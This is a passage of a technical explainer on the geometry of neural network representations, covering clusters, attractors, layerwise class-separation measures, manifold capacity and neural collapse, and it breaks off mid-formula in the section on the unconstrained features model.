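# How the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks Form Stable Categories

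## What a category region is and what "stable" can mean

A neural network is a program built from layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually nobody specifies how the layers in between should arrange their activity, but inputs of one kind (photographs of cats, sentences in French) often come to produce patterns of activity that resemble each other and differ from the patterns for other kinds. Researchers have described these groupings as clusters, regions, basins and attractors, and have called them stable for several unrelated reasons. These terms have different meanings, and a measurement that supports one claim about a grouping can have no bearing on another.

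### From an input to a point in space

A layer with 512 units produces a list of 512 numbers for each input, one per unit. That list is the input's representation at that layer. We can treat it as a point in a space with 512 axes, where two inputs are close together when their lists are nearly the same. Although no one can picture such a space, distances and angles work in it as they do in three dimensions.

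A feedforward network passes each input once through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, write it as a chain:

F = A_L ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ A_1, with A_i(x) = W_i x + b_i

Each A_i multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, which can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift the space. Between these steps, σ applies the same nonlinear function to every coordinate, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer of a classifier has no such function after it, so it can divide the space only by flat boundaries, and the earlier layers have to move the classes to where flat boundaries can separate them. Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* illustrates this with two entangled spirals of points, which successive layers stretch and squeeze until a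 straight line separates them. But Ren and Lim prove that no ReLU network with three units per layer, however deep, can separate two interlocked rings so that a plane fits between them. Wider layers make this possible, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

A recurrent network feeds its state back into the same weights at every step. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (Linsley, Ashok and colleagues, 2020) gives the update for a vision network that receives one unchanging image x as h(t+1) = F(x, h(t)). The new state, h(t+1), depends on the image and the previous state, h(t). *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that one can unroll any finite run of such a network into a feedforward network with a set of layers for each step. Unlike the layers of an ordinary feedforward network, the unrolled layers repeat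 the same weights at every step. A recurrent network can also run for any number of steps, while a feedforward network's depth is part of its design.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the standard design, a pass through a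 transformer is feedforward because each layer has different weights, although it can look like one state evolving over time because every layer adds to the same vector.

### Clusters and decision regions

A cluster is a group of representations, from many inputs, that lie close together with emptier space around them. A decision region is the set of all points that receive one label. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, write it as R_y = {x : f(x) = y}, where f is the classifier and y the label. They apply this definition to images, but it also works at an inner layer if f stands for the remaining layers. Every point that f can label belongs to some decision region, including points that no real input produces, so these regions can reach far beyond the data. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*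 (2023) reports a theorem that, under a restriction on layer width, each decision region of a ReLU network is either empty or unbounded.

An example with a single unit shows that clusters and decision regions don't always match. Suppose the network outputs "A" when the unit's activation is positive and "B" when it is negative.

- Inputs spread evenly from -1 to 1 fall into two decision regions, and there is no cluster anywhere.
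- Cats between 2.9 and 3.1 and dogs between 4.9 and 5.1 form two tight clusters, and both receive the label "A". Moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would give each cluster a decision region of its own without shifting a single representation.

A category region is a part of representation space that holds the inputs of one kind and few others. Unlike a cluster, it doesn't require those inputs to be crowded together. If all the positive inputs in the evenly spread case are cats, the positive half of the axis is a category region but not a cluster.

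In full-sized networks too, accuracy cannot show whether representations form clusters, because it depends only on the predicted labels. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes a way to add layers to any trained classifier that replace its last representation with a code for the label it predicts: (1, 0, 0, …) for the first class, (0, 1, 0, …) for the second, and so on. The predictions stay the same, but the representations now sit on as many points as there are labels.

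The overall shape of a decision region also doesn't determine how close its edge is to the images in it. Swaminathan and Akgün drew 1,000 closed loops for each of six image classifiers, with each loop passing through four images that had the same predicted label. For all 6,000 loops, they could build a surface across the loop whose sampled points kept that label. At the resolution they tested, the regions behaved like single pieces without holes. Small, well-chosen changes to an image can still push it over a boundary, so even a large region in one piece can have its edge close to most of the images in it.

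### Fixed points, attractors and the slope test

The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that change them over time; the values at one moment are its state. An autonomous map is an update rule that is the same at every step. Linsley's F is an autonomous map when the image x is held constant. A recurrent network that receives a new word at each step does not follow a single autonomous map, so researchers usually hold the input constant before they look for attractors. A stack of layers with different weights does not follow a single autonomous map either.

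Let f be an autonomous map. A fixed point is a state that f sends to itself, f(x*) = x*. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) calls a fixed point an attractor if all states in some neighbourhood of it converge to it when f is applied repeatedly. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states that converge to it. A repeller is a fixed point that nearby states move away from. Attractors can also be larger than a point. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) lists lines, rings and repeating cycles. Hopfield networks, the classic attractor model of memory, store each memory as a point attractor.

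We can test whether a fixed point is an attractor by computing the Jacobian J there, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. A small push δ away from the fixed point becomes roughly Jδ after one application, J²δ after two, and so on. Whether the push grows or shrinks in the long run depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which the matrix scales the directions that it does not turn (complex eigenvalues describe a rotation combined with scaling). If every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, small pushes die out and the point is an attractor. If any is above 1 in absolute value, some pushes grow and the point is not an attractor. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. Because the test uses only the slopes at the fixed point, it cannot show how large the basin is.

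The map x → tanh(2x) is a one-dimensional example of all of this. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at -1 and 1. The map has fixed points at 0, about +0.957 and about -0.957. In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope, here 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). At 0 the slope is 2, so 0 repels nearby points. At ±0.957 it is about 0.17, so both outer points attract, and each application removes roughly five sixths of any small remaining distance.

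| Applications | Start at -0.1 | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | -0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2 | -0.38 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 3 | -0.64 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 4 | -0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 5 | -0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Every positive start ends at +0.957 and every negative start at -0.957, so the two basins are the two halves of the line, with 0 as the border. One application does little to separate them. It moves -0.1 and 0.1 from 0.2 apart to 0.4 apart, but it also widens the gap between 0.1 and 0.5, which belong to the same basin. Starts spread evenly from -1 to 1 still fill an unbroken stretch afterwards, though more thinly in the middle. Repeated applications produce the two categories, and after five, only the starts within about 0.03 of zero remain between -0.7 and 0.7.

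Each step also has to apply the same map. Five feedforward layers that each happened to compute tanh(2x) would reproduce the table exactly. But if a sixth layer computed tanh(0.5x), it would send 0.957 to 0.45, so the value would not stay at its apparent resting place.

A network trained for a single pass can still have attractors when it is iterated. An autoencoder is a feedforward network trained to reproduce its input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small photographs until its outputs matched them almost perfectly, then fed each output back in as the next input. Many corrupted photographs converged to the originals, and at all 500 originals every eigenvalue was below 1. This is striking because a close fit makes each photograph very nearly a fixed point but does not ensure that nearby inputs converge to it. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized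 Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) shows that in very wide two-layer networks, an eigenvalue of 1 can remain and the attractors can fail to form when the training examples are small vectors.

### Four meanings of "stable"

A structure is stable if it stays the same while something else changes. In work on representations, the thing that changes can be the activation, the number of times a map is applied, the weights, or the inputs.

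Researchers can test stability by changing an activation slightly and watching the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the residual stream in small steps from its value for "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value for the same phrase with "very" replaced by "in". The model's output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found in six language models that pushes along directions tied to one concept, such as gender or wealth, disturbed later layers sooner than pushes along mixtures of two such directions.

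A system can be insensitive to small pushes at a state without settling there. At x = 2, the tanh map has a slope of about 0.003, so a push of 0.1 changes the output by less than 0.001. But the state still moves from 2 to 1.0, and then to 0.96. A system can also settle at a state and still amplify small pushes away from it at first. The map (a, b) → (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) has an attractor at the origin, where both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a push of 0.1 along b grows to a displacement of about 1 after one step before dying away.

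Changing the input is another test of stability, since the layers can magnify a small change. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that had reached neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink almost to a single point. They altered each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, choosing the changes to mislead the network. The representations of the altered images landed almost exactly on the mean of the class the attack targeted. Tight clusters gave no protection, although networks trained on such altered images did keep their tight clusters.

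By definition, a state on an attractor stays on it when the same map is applied again, but good performance doesn't show that a network's states will do this. Linsley and colleagues trained a recurrent network to trace a contour through clutter in six steps. On 10,000 images held out from training, its tracings scored 0.98 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones, but they deteriorated when the network kept running to step 40. A second version, trained with a penalty that limits the local slopes, had the same held-out score, but its state moved an average distance of only about 2 between steps 6 and 40, compared with about 44 for the first.

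Further training changes the weights and therefore the map. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained small recurrent networks on a task in which the right response to one symbol depended on a hidden ten-step clock. Early in training, each symbol had a single attracting fixed point. The largest eigenvalue at that point then slowly rose. Around the time it passed 1, the point stopped attracting, a cycle appeared around it, and accuracy on the clock-dependent symbol rose quickly. While the early fixed points attracted the state, the network could not keep track of the time. Later training may therefore have to remove an attractor that a half-trained network has formed.

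Finally, the inputs can change. Hui and colleagues measured the spread of each class around its mean in a standard image classifier, separately for training images and for new images from the same classes. Only the training images collapsed towards their class means. With larger training sets, the new images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly.

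## Measuring how well classes separate, layer by layer

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show in which layers the classes came apart. To find this out, researchers compare layers, using much the same procedure each time:

1. Choose a set of inputs and label them. The labels can differ from the ones in training, so one can check whether a network that only learned to fill in missing words separates nouns from verbs.
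2. Choose the layers. In networks with skip connections, researchers often measure once per block of layers.
3. Run every input through the network with its weights frozen, and record the representation at each chosen layer.
4. For each layer, compute a number that measures how well the labelled groups separate.
5. Plot that number against depth.

The fourth step leaves the most room for choice, and the shape of the curve can depend on it.

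### Spread within and between classes

One option is to compare distances. Let z_ki be the representation of input i in class k, μ_k the mean of the n_k inputs in that class, μ the overall mean and N the number of inputs. Two covariance matrices describe the spread:

Σ_W = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i (z_ki − μ_k)(z_ki − μ_k)ᵀ

Σ_B = (1/N) Σ_k n_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of the within-class matrix Σ_W is the variance of one unit around its class means. The matching entry of the between-class matrix Σ_B is the variance of that unit's class means. The trace, written tr, adds up the diagonal, so tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance from an input to its class mean, and tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, divide tr(Σ_W)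 by tr(Σ_B) to get the scatter ratio. A smaller ratio means better separation.

For example, a layer with two units might place class A at (2,1) and (2,-1) and class B at (-2,1) and (-2,-1). The class means are (2,0) and (-2,0), and the overall mean is (0,0). Every point lies 1 away from its class mean, so tr(Σ_W) = 1. Each class mean lies 2 away from the overall mean, so tr(Σ_B) = 4. The scatter ratio is 1/4 = 0.25.

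The division matters because a layer could make every class tight by shrinking all its activity towards one point, without separating the classes. Dividing also cancels changes in overall scale, since doubling every activation multiplies both traces by four.

Rescaling a single unit does change the ratio. If the second unit's activations were 10 times larger, the ratio would be 100/4 = 25, although the same vertical line would still separate the classes with the same gap. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias that feed a unit by 10 and dividing the weights that lead out of it by 10 rescales the unit without changing the network's outputs. So a high ratio doesn't mean that classes overlap, and two networks with identical outputs can have very different ratios.

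### Probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that tests directly whether a flat boundary separates the classes. Researchers fit it to the recorded activations and then score it, preferably on inputs they didn't use for fitting.

Probe accuracy can reach its maximum in early layers even though later layers still rearrange the classes. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Probes on the early layers classified the training images almost perfectly, but the representations of each class continued to cluster more tightly in later layers.

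A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Suppose one unit is positive for indoor photographs and negative for outdoor ones, and the next layer multiplies that unit by zero. A probe could classify the photographs perfectly from that unit, even though the unit has no effect on the output. To learn whether later layers use a distinction, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

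### Manifold capacity

A probe tests one way of dividing the inputs. Manifold capacity measures how many classes a layer can hold while a flat boundary can still divide them into two groups in almost any way. A manifold is the set of all representations of one class, such as a dog seen from every angle, though in practice it is a cloud of recorded points.

Each of P classes in a layer of N units is randomly assigned to the plus side or the minus side with equal probability. An assignment works if some hyperplane (a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space) puts every class wholly on its assigned side. Nearly every assignment works when there are few classes, but the fraction falls almost to zero as the number of classes grows. The capacity α is the value of P/N at which half of the assignments work.

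For isolated points, a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the answer. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, states it as follows. Of the 2^P possible assignments, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can realize is

C(P, N) = 2 × [binom(P−1, 0) + binom(P−1, 1) + … + binom(P−1, N−1)]

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the points have no special alignment. The full row of these numbers, up to binom(P−1, P−1), adds up to 2^(P−1). When P = 2N the row has 2N entries and reads the same in both directions, so its first N entries make up exactly half the total. Half of all assignments therefore work, and the capacity is 2 points per unit. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16.

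The physicist Elizabeth Gardner later extended the result to boundaries that must keep a distance κ, the margin, from every point. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, rederive her formula for the capacity α in a few lines. In this formula, 1/α is the average of max(0, κ − z)², where z is a standard normal random number. At κ = 0 the average is 1/2, so the capacity is again 2, and a wider margin lowers the capacity.

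Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, replaced the points with line segments and balls. D is the number of directions in which a class varies, and R is its radius relative to the length of its centre vector. It is easiest to see how variation lowers capacity when R is infinite and each class fills D whole directions. The boundary must then run parallel to all PD directions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points, one per class. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity P/N of 2/(1 + 2D), or 2/3 when each class is an infinite line.

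For balls with many dimensions and a large radius, they derived the approximation

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

With R = 1 and D = 20, the formula gives 0.1, so a layer of 1,000 units could hold about 100 such classes, compared with 2,000 isolated points. (The exact value at R = 1 is 2/(D + 1), which gives 95 classes.) The formula fails for small balls. At R = 0.1 and D = 20, it gives a capacity of 5, above the maximum of 2. Small balls of many dimensions behave like points that the boundary must clear by a margin of R√D. Here the margin is about 0.45, for which Gardner's formula gives a capacity of about 1.

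*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) uses anchor points to describe real classes, which are not balls. An anchor point is the point of a class that helps determine the separating boundary, and it moves as the positions and labels of the other classes vary. Its typical distance from the centre gives the class's effective radius, and the number of directions in which it varies gives the effective dimension. Variation within the class that never affects a boundary has little effect on either measure. Balls with this radius and dimension have nearly the same capacity as the real class.

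Real classes seldom lie in independent random directions, as this theory assumes. Cats and dogs may have similar class means, and both may vary along a shared direction for lighting. Later analyses therefore add a third quantity, the correlation of centres, which is the average absolute correlation between pairs of class means. Capacity falls as this correlation rises.

In 2025 Chou and colleagues published a newer version called GLUE, for "geometry linked to untangling efficiency", which also accounts for shared directions of variation. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) contrasts GLUE with the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest possible margin using all units at once. GLUE averages separability over random lower-dimensional projections of the layer. Capacity is P divided by the critical number of dimensions. This measure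 gives a graded result even for a few classes in a wide layer, where a best-case test would nearly always succeed. According to *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), one can estimate capacity by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, and the radius in this theory acts as a noise-to-signal ratio.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeats a check of GLUE on artificial data, with two classes of 200 points in 1,000 dimensions. It varies the radius, the dimension, the alignment of the centres and the alignment of the axes one at a time. It finds that each estimate follows the true value and that increasing any of the four lowers capacity. The effect of aligned axes may depend on the set-up, because for ideal spheres, correlations between the axes act like smaller radii, which would raise capacity.

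### Curves of separation against depth

In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019) plot their own measure, the generalized discrimination value. They first rescale the activations so that every unit has mean zero and the same spread. They then subtract the average distance between inputs of different classes from the average distance between inputs of the same class, and normalize the result to make layers of different widths comparable. Shuffled labels give 0 and perfect separation gives -1. Two round clusters centred on (0,0) and (1,1) score -0.72 if their variance along each axis is 0.04, and -0.14 if it is 1. The rescaling removes the problem of the single stretched unit, but it also gives a nearly inactive unit as much weight as a very active one.

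Researchers trained 15-layer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) on three image sets and measured images held out from training. The value fell quickly and then levelled off or fell more slowly, though in the harder sets it first stayed flat or rose.

| Image set | Layers before the fall | Layers of rapid fall | Value at the end of the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 5 | about -0.4 |
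| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 5 | about -0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 5 | 5 | about -0.1 |

So a layer can be useful even if it leaves the classes no further apart, or moves them closer together. On CIFAR-10, networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, but the shallower ones stopped earlier.

Digit classes also separated in deep belief networks, which Schilling and colleagues trained without labels. Each layer learned to model the activity of the layer below. The discrimination value fell for about 30 layers, then slowly rose. It fell faster for the easily distinguished digits 0, 1 and 6 than for 4, 7 and 9, which suggests that training sharpened clusters already present in the images. This sharpening doesn't carry over to every set of classes. In ResNet50, a large image classifier, the value never fell rapidly across 175 layers when the test images came from a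 different collection with different classes.

Schilling and colleagues object to measuring hidden layers by probe accuracy because the score depends on both the layers and the added classifier. When the network's weights are frozen, training a probe doesn't change the representations, but the probe's score still depends on how it is trained. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) shows this with classifiers trained to predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to guess hidden words. For the same activations, accuracy rose from layer to layer when the classifiers were trained on 80% of the data, but fell when they were trained on 10%.

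The same study measured manifold capacity in BERT, three of its variants and an early GPT model, using 50 examples of each word or grammatical category. When a mask marker replaced the word, so that the model had to infer it from context, capacity rose with depth for words, parts of speech and named entities, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. When the model could see the word, capacity fell with depth, most steeply for words. This makes sense because the input embedding already separates words, and later layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence.

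For words that can serve as at least three parts of speech, however, the capacity of the part-of-speech classes rose even when the word was visible, most strongly in the middle layers. The word alone does not determine its part of speech in these cases, so the context provides further information. Capacity can therefore rise or fall across the layers of the same network, depending on the inputs and the labels.

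Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this dependence on labels to locate memorization. They shuffled some of the training labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, until it also learned the false labels. They measured the mislabelled images twice, grouped once by their false labels and once by their true labels. With 50 images per class, a layer with no class structure has a capacity of 2/50 = 0.04, because the boundary has to sort each image separately.

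When test accuracy peaked, the false groups were still near this floor. The true groups separated better with depth, even though training was pushing the network to give those images other labels. By the end of training, capacity in the last few layers had jumped for the false groups and fallen for the true groups, while the early layers had hardly changed. Stephenson and colleagues then reset only the weights of the last convolutional layer to their values from an earlier point in training, and the network recovered more than 90% of its best test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the curves alone because it shows that undoing the change in one late layer undoes most of the harm.

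### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a far more regular curve. Their measure is

D = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ. Only spread along those directions counts. For the four points above, D is 0, because the means differ only horizontally and all the spread within the classes is vertical. Stretching the second axis leaves it at 0. But if the means differed along a slanted direction, rescaling one unit would change this measure too.

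He and Su report that each layer multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, so that after l layers D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0 and log D falls linearly with depth. They trained nine networks on Fashion-MNIST, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and three training methods. The correlation between log D and layer number was between -0.997 and -1.000 in all nine. The 4-layer networks give only four points each, so the 20-layer ones are better evidence. In one of these, ρ was 0.818, which means D halves every 3.45 layers and drops to about 2% of its starting value over 19 layers.

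The straight line appears only after long training. Before training, D can rise with depth. Early in training the first layers improve fastest, and the later ones catch up. In a 20-layer network the line began to appear around epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and grew clearer up to epoch 600. He and Su found that it emerges earlier in training than neural collapse. They also found it in convolutional networks and, measured per block, in networks with skip connections. Adding layers did not always lower the final D. The best depth was 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

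Researchers have proved that class separation changes by a constant factor per layer in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) supply the first step of the proof in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*. They start from orthogonal weight matrices, which scale all directions by the same small number ε, and from inputs preprocessed to have uncorrelated features of equal variance. Training then changes each matrix only within a small subspace, whose dimension is about twice the number of classes. Without a penalty on large weights, every other direction keeps its starting scale ε.

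Wang and colleagues derive the constant rate by assuming that trained weights have this form. Suppose the network has L layers and each class has n training inputs, with all inputs of length 1 and at right angles to each other.

- Each class mean starts with length 1/√n and has to end as a label vector of length 1, so the network must stretch it by √n in total.
- If the layers share this equally, each stretches the class means by n^(1/(2L)), which multiplies tr(Σ_B) by n^(1/L).
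- Differences within a class lie mostly in the directions that training left alone, so each layer multiplies tr(Σ_W) by about ε².
- The scatter ratio therefore changes by a factor of about ε²/n^(1/L) at every layer. With n = 64, L = 6 and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.09/2 = 0.045.

This has the same form as He and Su's law, though for a different measure and under much stricter conditions. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular, and each must have at least as many numbers as there are training inputs. CIFAR-10 fails the second condition, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. These conditions also mean that a flat boundary can already separate the classes in the raw inputs. The proof shows one way a constant rate can arise, but leaves open why ReLU networks with ordinary data should have one. Wang and colleagues also prove that the angles between class means stay above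 a bound that rises linearly with depth, though the angles themselves need not rise linearly.

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) write in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* that "just as many networks do not abide by" the law. They plotted the logarithm of the scatter ratio while varying nonlinearity and training noise. They controlled nonlinearity with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope (1 makes the network linear, 0 gives the ordinary ReLU). The noise came from corrupted data, a higher learning rate, smaller batches of examples or dropout (switching off random units).

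With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers did most of the separating. Adding noise straightened the curve, and with still more noise the early layers did most of the separating. On MNIST, the networks with the straightest curves had the highest test accuracy. In a convolutional network whose late layers did most of the separating, increasing the noise during training straightened the curve and improved accuracy, as the researchers had predicted.

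To explain the pattern, Shi and colleagues compare the network to a row of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. The stretch of each spring represents the separation that one layer adds, friction represents nonlinearity, and shaking represents noise. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction, each spring stretches more than the one behind it, by the friction divided by the stiffness, and shaking the row evens them out. In this model, classes separate at a constant rate per layer when nonlinearity and noise happen to balance. The model reproduces the shapes of the curves, but it is an analogy, since they matched friction to nonlinearity by its effects and did not derive it from the equations of training.

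The curves from Schilling and colleagues start flat and then fall suddenly, but this does not contradict He and Su outright. Both groups used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Schilling and colleagues plotted a different measure, without logarithms, on held-out images.

### Samples and baselines

Too few inputs can make classes look well separated in any layer. In a layer of 512 units, a hyperplane can split 400 points with no special alignment into any two groups, so a probe could perfectly fit random labels on 400 photographs. More data does not remove every such effect. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer* describes how, in high dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate any one sample from all the rest, even when the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

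The scatter ratio has a similar problem. If labels are random, K classes of n inputs each give a ratio of roughly (n − 1) × K/(K − 1). With ten classes, that is about 1.1 for 2 inputs per class and about 54 for 50 inputs per class. A ratio of 1 could therefore mean strong separation with 50 inputs per class, or none with 2. Shuffling the labels and measuring again gives the value expected by chance.

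An untrained copy of the network is a second useful baseline, since random layers can make classes easier for a probe to separate. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a ReLU layer makes two sets of points separable by a hyperplane if, for each point in the first set, at least one unit separates it from the whole second set. A wide enough random layer can contain such units by chance.

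Schilling and colleagues found that classes were better separated in the training images than in the test images, in every layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. He and Su computed their law on training data only, so it describes how a network arranges examples it has already fitted.

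## Checking the last layer for collapse, and predicting when it appears

Most classifiers end with a linear layer that turns the last representation h into one score per class, s_k = w_k · h + b_k, and they predict the class with the highest score. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for an input of class k is log(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)) − s_k. This loss approaches zero as the score for class k rises further above the others, but it always stays above zero, so training can keep changing the network even after it classifies every training image correctly. The last layer often then settles into a regular arrangement called neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink to a point and the points spread out evenly.

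### The four properties

Papyan, Han and Donoho first described this arrangement in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven sets of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. Within each set, every class had the same number of training images. They tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each of the 21 pairings of network and image set, training 480 networks in all, and analysed the network with the lowest final test error in each pairing. Training lasted 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the rest. They count the late stage from the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), because mislabelled images can keep it from reaching 100%.

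All measurements use the last representations of the training images, except where noted. Let m_k = μ_k − μ be the centred mean of class k, where μ_k is the class mean and μ is the overall mean.

- The classes become tight. The representations of each class shrink to their mean, so Σ_W goes to zero. The measure is tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, which is He and Su's separation measure divided by the number of classes.
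- The class means spread evenly. The centred means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, as wide as possible. One measure is the standard deviation of their lengths divided by the average length. Another is the average distance of the pairwise cosines from -1/(K−1).
- The classifier aligns with the means. Each weight vector w_k comes to point in the direction of m_k. To measure this, one stacks the weight vectors into one matrix and the centred means into another, scales both to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them.
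- The network follows the nearest-mean rule. It picks the class whose mean lies closest to h. The measure is the share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree.

These measures fell towards zero across the pairings and kept falling after training error reached zero. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points in the late stage, although it fell in three of the 21 pairings.

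Papyan and colleagues prove that two of the four properties follow from the other two. If the classes are perfectly tight and perfectly spread, the best linear classifier for them must be aligned with the means and must follow the nearest-mean rule. The nearest-mean rule follows because, when w_k is a multiple of m_k and all the m_k are equally long, the class with the largest product m_k · (h − μ) is also the class whose mean is nearest to h.

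### The angle between classes

The number -1/(K−1) is the lowest cosine that all pairs of K vectors of length 1 can share. If every pair has cosine c, the squared length of the vectors' sum is K + K(K−1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than -1/(K−1). The simplex frame is the arrangement that reaches this limit.

With K = 4 classes, the cosine is -1/3, an angle of about 109.5°, and the vectors point from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. With K = 10, the cosine is -1/9, an angle of about 96.4°. With 1,000 classes, the angle is barely more than 90°.

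The frame fits only in a space with at least K−1 dimensions. At the limit the vectors add up to zero, so each one is determined by the others and they span at most K−1 dimensions. To show that they span no fewer, suppose some weighted sum a_1v_1 + … + a_Kv_K is zero. Its dot product with v_j gives a_j + c(A − a_j) = 0, where A is the sum of the weights. This equation has the same solution for every j, so the weights must all be equal. The only weighted sums that equal zero are therefore multiples of the plain sum, so any K−1 of the vectors are independent.

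Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, prove that in a simplified model of training, classes still shrink to points when the layer is narrower. The points spread out on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Four classes in a plane would sit at the corners of a square, where neighbours have a cosine of 0 instead of the -1/3 they would have in three dimensions.

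Centring the class means changes the angles between them. When a network is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the raw class means can end up at right angles to one another. If they are also equally long, subtracting the overall mean turns them into a simplex frame. For three classes with means at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the cosine between any two centred means is -1/2, which matches the formula.

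### What the measures can miss

In practice none of the measures reaches zero, and they have different scales. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each value with its value before training. In one ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST with the standard recipe, tightness improved by 99.3%, even spread by 63% and alignment by 75%. So the classes can be very tight while their means are still some way from a perfect simplex.

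The original measure of tightness, like He and Su's, can be zero even when classes have not shrunk to points. It therefore makes sense to also compute the scatter ratio, with its own threshold.

The nearest-mean rule is the least informative of the four properties. Zhao and colleagues found that networks satisfied it whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, whether or not the other properties held.

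### Why free features collapse

A full network is hard to analyse because its weights tie the representations of all inputs together. The unconstrained features model leaves out everything before the last layer. It treats each last-layer representation as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any output at all. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, write it as the problem of minimizing

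(1/N) Σ_k Σ_i ℓ(W h_ki + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_k Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

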